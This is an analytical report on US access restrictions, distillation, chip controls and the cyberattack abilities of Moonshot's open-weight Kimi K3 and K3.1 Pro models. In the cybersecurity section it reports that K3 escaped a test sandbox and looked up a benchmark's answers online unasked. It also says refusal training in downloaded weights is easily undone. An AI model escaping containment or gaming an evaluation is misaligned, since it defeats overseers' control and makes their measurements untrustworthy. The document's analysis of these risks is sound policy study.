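- Therefore, withholding the models did not slow Chinese labs.

Werdmuller (2026) made a broad version of this argument in *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing*, calling the closed American strategy "doomed to failure". Williams (2026) was more cautious in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, written for the think tank CSIS in September. She suggested that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

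The broad version treats two separate policies as one. American labs have kept the weights of their best models private for years, but they only began reserving whole models for vetted users on a large scale in 2026. When Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a Chinese lab that never had the weights of GPT or Claude lost only the chance to see Mythos's answers.

### Restrictions that barely overlapped with Kimi's training

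The June restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 lasted less than three weeks and ended a week before Moonshot launched K3. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes months to train, so most of K3 almost certainly existed before the restrictions began. Other strong American models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, remained available throughout June.

K3.1 Pro is an even poorer test of whether the June restrictions slowed Chinese labs. Moonshot made it by training K3 further and released it 99 days after K3. If most of the extra training took place between the two launches, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and later Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, were on public sale at the time. The American labs did ban Chinese customers from using these models, but those bans date from 2024 and 2025 and were not part of the June restrictions.

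Mythos did stay restricted the whole time. But Fable, the public version, mainly lacked answers about hacking and biology, so restricting Mythos could hardly have slowed Moonshot in building models that write ordinary software. Testing whether it slowed Chinese labs at anything would require comparing how far they lag in the restricted subjects with how far they lag elsewhere.

K3 partly fits that prediction. The Decoder reported that an independent British test found K3's cyber abilities far behind those of frontier models. But K3 was also well behind in mathematics, which nobody had restricted. K3.1 Pro doesn't help settle the question, because Moonshot says it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data.

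### Why a shrinking gap proves little

There is reasonable evidence that Chinese models narrowed the gap with closed models. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated a lag of six to ten months. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that K3 had cut the gap to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed six to nine.

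According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Dean W. Ball said that K3 matched "the best public models from Q1 2026" in coding sessions. The first quarter ended three and a half months before K3 came out, so his estimate is close to Lambert's. But Epoch AI had found that the gap widened slightly up to May.

Even where the gap shrank, much of the change came too early to show that the restrictions failed. The British comparison starts in 2025, but Anthropic first limited Mythos to selected partners in April 2026, the same month DeepSeek released V4 Pro.

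American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, Axios reported in July. K3 showed that those estimates overstated the American lead, but the lead could have been smaller than expected whether restrictions widened it, narrowed it or had never been imposed.

The argument also requires an estimate of how far Chinese labs would have trailed without the restrictions. Suppose they trailed by five months before a restriction and by three months after it. If they would otherwise have trailed by only two, the restriction added a month to their lag, even though the gap shrank. If they would have trailed by three anyway, it had no effect. The published lag is three months in both cases, so it can't be used to determine whether the restriction slowed them.

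A restriction can also shrink the gap by slowing the leader. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's international affairs site, reported in July that many experts worried that strict safeguards were putting American firms at a disadvantage. The June directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using its best models, and the company had to train a new classifier before it could restore the models. Anthropic probably lost some research time, though it can't have lost much in 19 days. A longer ban on the same terms could do real damage to a lab that uses its own models for research.

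Not every restriction was meant to slow China. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing so that the makers of critical software could find and patch flaws, as Fortune explained. Its success would be measured by the number of flaws its members fixed before attackers could find them, which K3.1 Pro's benchmark scores don't measure. The June directive is harder to judge because the government never gave Anthropic its detailed reasons in writing.

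So the conclusion doesn't follow, but neither does the claim that the restrictions preserved an American lead, because neither side knows what would have happened without them. It is more useful to look at which of a Chinese lab's methods a restriction could block. A lab like Moonshot can keep pace by distilling public models, doing its own reinforcement learning, reading published research, and getting Nvidia chips, including by renting them abroad. Restricting access to American models directly blocks only distillation.

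### How much distillation explains

Distilling a closed model is inexpensive, whether a lab trains its own model on the closed model's answers or has the closed model grade its own model's answers. A million answers of 40,000 tokens each would cost about $800,000 at Claude Opus 5.5's output price of $20 per million tokens, plus the cost of the input. Moonshot raised more than $1.2 billion in its two funding rounds before April. A closed lab therefore has to identify distillers, because it can't rely on its prices to deter them.

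Anthropic accused Moonshot of illicit distillation in February 2026, before K3 existed. OpenAI has made similar accusations against Chinese labs, according to DW. TMTPost's *杨植麟和Kimi，拿了DeepSeek的旧剧本*, a Chinese article from 24 July, says that Anthropic's chief executive told a congressional hearing that K3 had been distilled from the company's model. This account is second-hand, and even if it is accurate, it doesn't show how much Moonshot copied or how much K3 gained, because distillation can mean anything from using a few thousand answers to fix the model's tone to using millions of long coding sessions.

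Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI model ranking platform Arena, thinks K3 doesn't fit the usual explanation for Chinese labs' progress. He told The Information that the labs "might actually just be really good at developing models". K3 had just topped Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. If K3 were only a copy of those models, it should not have beaten them.

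That is suggestive, but a distilled model can beat its teacher. The lab can discard the teacher's bad answers, combine the strengths of several teachers, or train the student further. Lambert makes this general point in Interconnects, although he too believes that illicit distillation contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". He argues that Moonshot has solved many of the same data, model design and training problems as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that copying alone can't explain how good K3 is. He has met the Moonshot team and admires them, so he is better informed than most commentators but perhaps a little less impartial.

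Florian Brand of Prime Intellect told Ji and Pedone that the concerns were largely overblown, because distillation is common and takes up only a small part of training. But a short stage of training can have a large effect. Moonshot did not change the initial training for K3.1 Pro, yet the model scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Artificial Analysis's tests, up from K3's 13%. Moonshot's own figure was 65.7%.

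Brand is right that American labs use the technique too. Thinking Machines used outputs from Kimi K2.5 when it fine-tuned Inkling. This doesn't mean Thinking Machines can't build models.

The case for distillation rests partly on K3's poor results in cybersecurity and mathematics, which The Decoder suggests could be signs of it. Distillation could plausibly explain the weakness in cybersecurity, because Fable 5 passes dangerous requests to an older model, so a lab copying Fable's answers would get few good ones about hacking. But no such filter blocks mathematics, and a lab that had copied American models on a large scale could have had as many excellent mathematical answers as it wanted. The physicist Stephen Hsu's explanation, that Chinese labs have not made mathematics and science a priority, fits that weakness better.

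K3.1 Pro's scores also suggest that Moonshot trained it mainly on tasks the company had built itself, not by copying Opus 5.5. In Moonshot's own comparison, the model nearly matched Opus on ordinary command-line work but was 25 points behind it on the scientific version of the test. Opus would have answered scientific tasks as readily as ordinary ones, so if Moonshot had relied on copying it, the company would have had to leave out most of the science, which is possible but an odd choice. The gap makes more sense if Moonshot had built more of its own tasks for software than for science.

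Distillation may well have helped K3 or its predecessors, and K3.1 Pro would have inherited the benefit. But distillation is a poor explanation for the improvement between July and October. Anthropic's records of suspicious accounts, or an admission by Moonshot, would be better evidence than the scores.

### Moonshot's own reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check doesn't require a stronger model to learn from. Moonshot AI credits this training for K3.1 Pro's improvement, and the model's scores did rise most on tasks of this type.

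The method has trouble getting started on tasks that are too hard. If all 16 of a model's attempts at a task fail, they get the same score, so there is no better attempt to reinforce. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 16 attempts on only 1.6% of tasks, compared with 56% if its chance is 5%.

This is why distillation can be necessary even if it makes up a tiny share of a model's training. A few thousand worked examples from a stronger model might raise the success rate from 0.1% to 5%, after which the lab's own training can raise it the rest of the way.

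But K3 could already do some of this work. It solved 13% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If it had a 13% chance on every task, 16 attempts at each would produce at least one success on 89% of them. The actual chances vary by task, and K3 probably had almost none on the hardest ones. Still, K3 succeeded often enough to learn from its own attempts, and Moonshot could give it harder tasks as it improved. Moonshot may have needed an American model's help to reach that point, but it no longer needed that help in July.

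A lab doing this needs a large supply of tasks, reliable tests and many chips. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he was hearing more about Chinese companies that produce training data, but that they were far behind the suppliers to Anthropic, which budgets billions of dollars for data. This may be why K3.1 Pro improved so unevenly. Software tasks are easier to produce in bulk than scientific tasks, which specialists have to write and check.

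### Published research

K3's attention mechanism, Kimi Delta Attention, is a good example of how ideas reach Moonshot. Lambert traces its history in Interconnects. Researchers introduced Gated DeltaNet in late 2024, building on an earlier design called Mamba. Moonshot developed a similar method, published it in a paper on the Kimi Linear model, and then used it in K3. Academic researchers did much of the early work. The idea took about a year and a half to get from a paper into one of the world's largest models.

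Restricting Claude or GPT would not have interrupted any of this. Governments could ask researchers to publish less, but American labs benefit from the same papers. Lambert notes that recent versions of Nvidia's Nemotron also mix attention with a Mamba-like design, and that he used Gated DeltaNet in Olmo Hybrid, an American open model. Moonshot publishes too, so some ideas now pass from Chinese labs to American ones.

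Better methods partly make up for having fewer chips. Moonshot says K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient to train as K2. If so, K3 needed about 40% of the computing that the old methods would have required for the same result. The figure doesn't show how efficient Moonshot is compared with OpenAI, which has also improved its methods since K2 came out and says little about them.

Lambert adds that catching up costs less than leading. The American labs spend heavily on finding out what works, including on ideas that fail. A follower can skip many of those failures once it sees a finished product. When OpenAI or Anthropic sells a model that can work on a program for hours, other labs learn that this is possible and roughly what kind of training might produce it. A lab could prevent this only by keeping its results secret as well as its model, which would make it hard to attract customers.

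### Chips at home and abroad

All of these methods require chips, and Moonshot is clearly at a disadvantage there. Chinese labs have far less computing power than their American competitors, although the gap in training may be smaller than the gap in total computing power. Lambert points out that AI use took off later in China, so labs there have needed a smaller share of their chips to serve customers. For example, if an American lab had 100,000 chips and used 30% of them for training, while a Chinese lab had 30,000 and used 70%, the American lab would train on 30,000 chips and the Chinese lab on 21,000.

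This advantage shrinks as a lab gains customers. When K3 became popular, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days. Any chips it then moved from training to serving customers would have slowed work on its next model. Once the weights are public, other companies can serve some of those customers, but Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) estimated that running the most capable version of K3 takes a cluster of Nvidia chips costing several million dollars.

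Nobody outside Moonshot knows exactly which chips trained K3 or K3.1 Pro. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said in July that Moonshot had developed K3 on Nvidia chips in violation of American export controls. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary that ChinaTechNews republished, said the companies concerned had not publicly addressed the allegation by the end of the month. Lambert had also heard that Chinese labs were getting "meaningful training compute" by skirting the controls.

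Using Nvidia chips does not prove a violation, because Chinese labs have also used them in overseas data centres without importing any. American rules made this harder in November 2026. That month, the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this overseas access entirely.

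A doubling to a year implies that major releases are now about six months apart. Moonshot released a new flagship about every three months in 2026, so the sources probably weren't counting updates like K2.6 and K3.1 Pro. K2 came out in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, about six months apart.

Releasing models every 12 months instead of every six would increase a lab's average lag. Suppose a lab is three months behind when it releases a model and falls a day further behind each day until the next release. With a release every six months, its lag grows from three months to nine and averages six. With a release every 12 months, the lag grows from three months to 15 and averages nine. In practice the lab would probably also be further behind on release day, because it would have less computing power to train each model. Updates like K3.1 Pro would reduce the lag, but they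 also require chips.

This forecast could be wrong, and Moonshot might find other chips. But the company has no obvious reason to exaggerate, since saying that a restriction will hurt gives Washington a reason to keep it. The forecast is also much more specific than anything known about the effect of restricting models. If chips abroad save Moonshot six months per major release, computing power has limited the company far more than any recent loss of access to Claude or GPT.

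A chip shortage may not limit every Chinese lab equally. Gul reports that Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips and that the model quickly reached OpenRouter's top three. This shows that a Chinese lab can make a useful and popular model without Nvidia, but not that Meituan could have made K3.1 Pro, because developers on OpenRouter often choose a model for its price. With so many Chinese labs competing, others could still release models during a shortage at Moonshot.

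Chip controls also give Chinese companies a reason to build their own hardware. O'Brien (2026) writes in *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* that American-led restrictions have spurred China's efforts to develop its own technology. Huawei was showing a new AI computing system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, at the Shanghai conference when K3 came out. A control that delays Moonshot by six months in 2027 could therefore be less effective by 2030. China would probably have tried to build its own AI chips anyway, but with less urgency and fewer guaranteed buyers.

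### Restrict more tightly or release more openly

People who believe that Chinese labs depend on American models conclude that American labs should guard their models better. One way is to check customers more strictly, but distillers can buy access through intermediaries, and they are hard to pick out because they are rare. Suppose a lab has a million customers and 100 of them are distilling its model. A detector that catches 90% of distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 10,090 customers, only 90 of them distillers. Distillers should be easier to find than this because they send so many requests, unless they spread the requests over thousands of accounts.

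Labs could also wait longer before releasing each model. Competitors would have nothing to copy during the delay, but only if all the leading labs waited. While Fable 5 was offline in June, a distiller could have used GPT-5.5 instead. A lab that waited alone would lose its customers to the others and protect very little. If all the labs waited, they would give up months of the revenue that pays for their next models. Moonshot would still have K3's weights, its own training tasks and the published research to work with during that time.

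Thompson (2026) draws the opposite lesson, that America should release more. In *深度分析：谁在害怕中国模型？*, a Chinese translation of his July essay for the newsletter Stratechery, he writes that Chinese labs can improve their open models by distilling American frontier models, but the frontier labs' terms of service prevent American open labs from doing the same. He wants Congress to establish that gathering training data is fair use. He also wants limits on distillation lifted and limits on using frontier models for cybersecurity relaxed.

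His proposal would help American open models and hurt Anthropic and OpenAI. It would not slow Moonshot, and might make things easier for the company. Thompson worries less about that than most people do because he thinks the threat is exaggerated. He thinks a shortage of computing power has pushed up American prices, and that Chinese models may cost no less to run than American ones. He expects the frontier labs to keep their advantage in cost and ability, and advises them to lower their prices and expand.

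Werdmuller thinks models give a company little protection, since a developer can replace one with another and keep the same prompts. He thinks customers stay because of the business around the model, such as contracts and connections to a company's other systems. If so, a lab could publish its weights and still keep much of its business, but a company that keeps its customers this way also has less to fear from Kimi. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that for 98% of customers a slightly better model "isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more". Opus 5.5 costs only 2.8 times as much per task as K3.1 Pro, so American labs have more room to compete than his figures suggest.

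If an American lab published its best weights, Chinese labs would get much more than a customer does. They could train the model further and see the probability it assigns to every possible next token, which teaches a student model more than a single finished answer does. Anyone whose main aim is to slow China should oppose such a release. The reason to favour it is that developers around the world will build on whatever open model is best, as Kyle Chan of Brookings argues, and that model is currently Chinese.

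Of the measures under discussion, limits on chips seem most likely to slow Moonshot down, and tighter limits on who may use American models seem least likely to. Even a successful restriction would only delay it. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that open models will eventually reach every important level of ability regardless of the law, and that three, six or nine months is "still a very short timeline" for dealing with the harm they could do.

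## Cyberattack skills in a model anyone can download

Fear of hacking motivated many of the American restrictions of 2026. Hacking is the only ability Moonshot says it deliberately weakened in Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, but the released model is still far better at security work than K3.

### Safeguards that stay on the developer's servers

Most safeguards on a closed model, such as classifiers, account bans and vetted access, depend on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a downloaded copy. The developer also trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and that training does carry over to the copy. But people who have the weights can often undo it easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute.

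A company that hosts Kimi for paying customers can monitor them and ban abusers. This should stop careless attackers, but determined ones will avoid that company.

Kimi's refusals also seem weak to begin with. When British and American officials tested K3 in July, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) or attack a simulated network. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* ranks AI agents that attack 100 practice websites and web services. K3.1 Pro refused nothing in those tests, but BB Arena left 11 of its 31 model configurations unranked because safety refusals had stopped each of them on more than ten targets.

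The precautions most likely to last in an open model are therefore those that affect what it learns before release.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI noticed that its model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. It traced this to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between initial training and post-training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Maier's claim that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack is only partly right, because Moonshot had included those security tasks, though perhaps to teach the model to find and fix flaws.

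To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained on the full data. Each had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with its protections switched on. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and succeeded if it made the target run code of its choosing. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released one solved 81.0%. K3 solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open-weight model, solved 85.7%, as Constantin reported.

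The test is unpublished, so outsiders can't repeat it, but the scores suggest it is small. They match 19, 17, 7 and 18 tasks out of 21, and no test with fewer tasks could produce all four. If there are 21 tasks, removing the data lowered the model's score by only two tasks, which could easily be luck. With 42 or 63 tasks, the same difference in scores would be somewhat stronger evidence that removing the data had an effect.

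The test may also understate the effect of the removal. The unfiltered version scored close to the maximum, so the test couldn't measure how well it would have done on harder targets. Allowing three attempts per task also hides some of the difference. If every task were equally hard, the unfiltered version's 90.5% within three attempts would mean a 54% chance per attempt, and the released model's 81.0% would mean 43%. An attacker would then need an average of 2.4 attempts with the released model instead of 1.8 with the unfiltered one, a minor inconvenience.

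According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot wants to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That is a narrower goal than making the model harmless. Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier objects that 81% is a high score for a model anyone can download, and that outsiders can't check the comparison with closed models.

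The comparison has another weakness. Closed models such as Claude Fable 5 come with classifiers that block many hacking requests, so the public has never been able to use their full hacking ability. An attacker who downloads K3.1 Pro can use all of K3.1 Pro's.

Neither Maier nor AsiaOne mentions testing whether further training would restore what Moonshot removed. It probably would, since the unfiltered version shows that a model of this design can learn the material. Retraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes a lot of expensive chips, suitable data and people who know how to use them. Governments have these, but most criminals don't. By Moonshot's figures, though, a skilled attacker would gain so little that they might not bother.

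Moonshot may also have had a legal reason for the removal. A week before the launch, China proposed export controls that would ban technology for generating malware with AI and restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Moonshot must have chosen its training data before then, so the proposal could have influenced the decision only if the company knew about it in advance.

### Weaker than it could have been, stronger than K3

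K3.1 Pro scored 47.7 points higher than K3 at hacking, but 9.5 points lower than the unfiltered version. In a test of 21 tasks, K3 would have solved 7, K3.1 Pro 17 and the unfiltered version 19. The security data would therefore account for only two of the 12 tasks that the unfiltered version solved and K3 didn't, and the rest of the training for the other ten.

This is plausible because much of the work of exploiting a flaw is ordinary programming. The model has to read unfamiliar code, predict how it will behave, run it, work out why the prediction was wrong and try again without losing track. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro heavily on this kind of work. It also built the model from K3, which already had some security knowledge, and filtering the new training data doesn't erase that knowledge.

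K3.1 Pro is also better than K3 at defensive work. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Cyber Index, which measures how well models find and fix flaws without requiring them to build a working exploit. One of its three tests, CyberGym-E2E-AA, has 131 tasks in which a model must find a memory error in an open-source program, reproduce it and patch it. K3.1 Pro scored 95%, up from K3's 58%, according to Franzen. Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's tier for vetted defenders, scored 93%, a difference of only two or three tasks.

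K3.1 Pro scored 64% on the full index, up from 41%. If the three tests count equally, CyberGym accounts for about 12 of the 23 points gained, and the average on the other two tests rose from about 33% to 49%. Those two use private tasks, so their smaller increase is probably a better guide to how well the model will handle unfamiliar code.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a useful comparison because its weights are public too, although the tests may not all have used the same version of it:

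| Test | Type of work | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's exploit test | Attack | 33.3% | 81.0% | 85.7% |
| BB Arena | Attack | – | 12% | 21% |
| Cyber Index | Defence | 41% | 64% | 57% |

BB Arena's scores are low because the agents it tests get no source code or hints and must complete and prove all four stages of an attack. Claude Opus 5 led with 22 of the 100 targets as of 25 November, and K3.1 Pro came fifth. The ranking doesn't include newer American models such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so it is a poor measure of the open-closed gap. BB Arena also sells practice targets for training AI models, which gives it a reason to make its targets look difficult.

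DeepSeek's model did better than K3.1 Pro on both attack tests and worse on the defensive index. This is consistent with Moonshot's filtering having hurt attacking skills more than defensive ones, but the two models differ in many other ways. The results also suggest that releasing K3.1 Pro added less danger than its scores imply, because attackers already had an open model at least as good for their purposes. On BB Arena, DeepSeek's model was also much cheaper per solved target.

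### The British and American test of K3

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 together and published preliminary results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. Their assessment covers only K3. CAISI (2026) describes two main tests.

The first, ExploitBench, consists of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Models get credit for each stage they reach between triggering a flaw and running their own code on the target. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models, which the institutes didn't name, averaged 76.2%. K3 never reached the final stage, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

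K3 ran its own code in a third of the tasks in Moonshot's own test but in none of the V8 ones, so Moonshot's tasks were probably much easier. K3.1 Pro's score of 81% on Moonshot's test therefore doesn't mean that it could exploit most flaws in a modern browser. Its score on ExploitBench would be more informative.

The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. But K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts. CAISI concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

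An attacker needs to succeed only once. If K3 has a 10% chance per attempt, 22 attempts would give it a 90% chance of at least one success, though ten attempts are too few to establish the 10% figure. Repeated attempts can be cheap. AISI estimated that a run of the same maximum length cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A failed attempt on a real network may alert the defenders, but the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

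The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards, which is the right way to measure their full ability. But most people could use only the safeguarded versions, so the comparison makes K3 look less useful to an attacker than it was.

The security firm Irregular reached similar conclusions about K3. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 could keep track of a long attack and recover from failed approaches, which made it much more reliable than GLM-5.2. On a harder set of challenges called FrontierCyber, K3 made progress but solved none.

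Constantin reports that in August, K3 escaped from a test sandbox and looked up a benchmark's answers online. No attacker had asked it to. People who have downloaded K3 have to contain their own copies.

### The lead-time argument

If open models take some months to match the strongest closed ones, restricting access to the closed ones gives defenders that time to prepare, which AISI calls "preparation time". Anthropic followed this reasoning when it gave Mythos to the members of Project Glasswing first.

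The argument depends on how far open models lag in cybersecurity, which may differ from their general lag. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need an expert, and found it about four months behind. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it was almost seven months behind. AISI trusts the four-month figure more because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks to test on. It also says its setup probably underestimated the open models slightly.

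Epoch AI's separate estimate is similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, scores about where the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. These lags are longer than the 93 days by which K3.1 Pro trailed on a general index in December, so open models may be further behind in hacking than in most other work.

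AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict when open models will catch up with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two models from April 2026 that made some of the largest advances in hacking it had seen. A lag of four to seven months would put an open equivalent between August and November, and K3.1 Pro launched in that period. K3 was still far behind the best models in July. Testing K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench and The Last Ones would help show whether open models caught up on that schedule.

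A few months can make a large difference to defenders. Suppose that software makers need two months to find and fix a set of flaws, and that each month afterwards a fifth of the remaining vulnerable machines install the update:

- With a four-month lead, 64% of the machines are still vulnerable when the open model arrives.
- With a seven-month lead, 33% are.
- With a ten-month lead, 17% are.

In this example, three extra months roughly halve the number of targets. Some machines will never get the update because nobody maintains them or the manufacturer has stopped supporting them. Their owners have to replace them or disconnect them from the internet.

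Most organisations can't get a restricted model, but they can still use the time to prepare. AISI cites advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI. The basics include installing updates quickly, limiting what each account can reach, and keeping backups that an intruder can't delete. Network monitoring is also worth paying for, because defenders have many chances to notice an AI agent that needs many attempts.

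### Whether defenders can use the time

Supporters of open models object that a restricted model helps only the defenders who are allowed to use it. Project Glasswing had about 200 members in June, which left out most hospitals, schools and small software companies. Moonshot argues that open weights let many more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. This argument is strongest for organisations that can't send their code to an outside company. An open model also doesn't block legitimate security tests for looking like attacks.

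Open-weight models are already being used for defense. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Cisco has released Antares, a family of open-weight models that look for vulnerabilities in code. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. He has a commercial interest in open models, but his company has also been the target of an AI attack.

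Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated and thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He told The Next Web that ransomware gangs, unlike hospitals, can change their tactics in a week.

Papadatos is right about the hospital. A software maker that uses K3.1 Pro to find a flaw can fix it, but the hospital stays vulnerable until it installs the update, and by then attackers may have learned about the flaw from the announcement. Moonshot's test used this kind of recently disclosed flaw and included a hint about where to look. If defenders use open models to find and announce many more flaws, organisations that update slowly could be worse off for a while.

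His recommendation is harder to carry out, because one lab can't do much alone. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro closed, attackers could still have used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Every lab can make the same excuse as long as another has published a comparable model, so holding back dangerous abilities would require the leading open labs to agree on a limit.

Moonshot's rule compares each release with the best closed models, so the amount of hacking ability it allows in an open model rises whenever Anthropic or OpenAI improves theirs. K3.1 Pro may be three months or more behind, as Moonshot says, but the rule doesn't require any particular delay. Taken literally, it would let the company release a model with a given hacking ability the day after a closed model reached it.

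## What Washington did and debated

American officials and members of Congress said very little in public about Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and November 2026. By the end of July, the White House, the Treasury and two House committees had all taken a position on K3 or its maker, Moonshot, but they seem to have made no comparable statement about K3.1 Pro. This may be partly because Moonshot launched it eleven days before the midterm elections. Officials had also already made their accusations against Moonshot and had little to add about an upgrade of the same model.

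A major Commerce Department rule on advanced chips took effect on 19 November, 27 days after K3.1 Pro came out, but it was almost certainly not a response to the model. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the rule as overdue and as a way for the department to answer its critics.

### The positions of July

*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) listed the questions K3 had raised for the administration: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies competition with China at the American Enterprise Institute, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

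David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI "czar" and now co-chair of his council of science advisers, called K3 "concerning" and blamed American regulation, citing blocked data centres, state AI laws and the push for federal approval of models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, according to *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI race"* in The Next Web.

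Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was more worried about theft. He told Fox Business on 21 July that the government would examine the best-known Chinese open-weight models and could sanction their makers if they had stolen from American labs (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). He added that the administration supported open-source models in general. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). He said the company had built "a sophisticated internal platform" to do this, according to the legal site Lawfare.

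Trump's own position is less clear. DW reported on 23 July that he was threatening to block American access to Chinese models, but did not quote him. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration had previously tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models, and that K3 had revived the effort. TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported that lobbyists were pressing Trump to treat open models as a security threat. Sacks, meanwhile, was publicly championing open models.

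### The industry letter and Anthropic's refusal

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" (Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir, investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, and the Linux Foundation. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says that Microsoft organised the letter and that it had 235 signatories by 2 August.

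The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. They concede that nobody controls the weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. The letter never mentions China or Kimi, so a company could sign it to protect American open models, to keep using cheap Chinese ones, or to sell more hardware. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips.

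OpenAI signed after the first 25 signatories, although OpenAI's Dean W. Ball had just warned against a world dominated by open-weight models. Signing committed OpenAI to little, since it did not have to publish any of its own models. Google also signed. By 27 July, Anthropic was the most prominent company that had not signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

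Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in a company statement that day. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote, and he agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control. He disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that giving many people access to a capability is bound to favour defenders over attackers. He thought the reverse was at least as likely.

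In his example from biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if all went well. He wants testing before release to settle such questions. He slightly overstates the disagreement, because the signatories wrote only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

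Amodei also argued on practical grounds against banning American businesses from using Chinese models. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression. It could do so with a model it never published, so restricting what American companies download would not prevent this. His second fear is misuse by criminals and terrorists, which a ban on legitimate businesses would be unlikely to stop. He instead supports keeping powerful chips out of China, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

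Anthropic would profit from the first two, since both would hold back its Chinese competitors. But a ban would have helped it more directly, by removing a cheaper product that its customers could switch to, and Amodei opposed a ban. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* accused the company of inconsistency, because it had made the letter's argument for itself in June, when the government forced Fable 5 offline. The accusation seems unfair, since in June the company asked for a transparent legal process for blocking unsafe releases, which is compatible with asking for mandatory tests in July.

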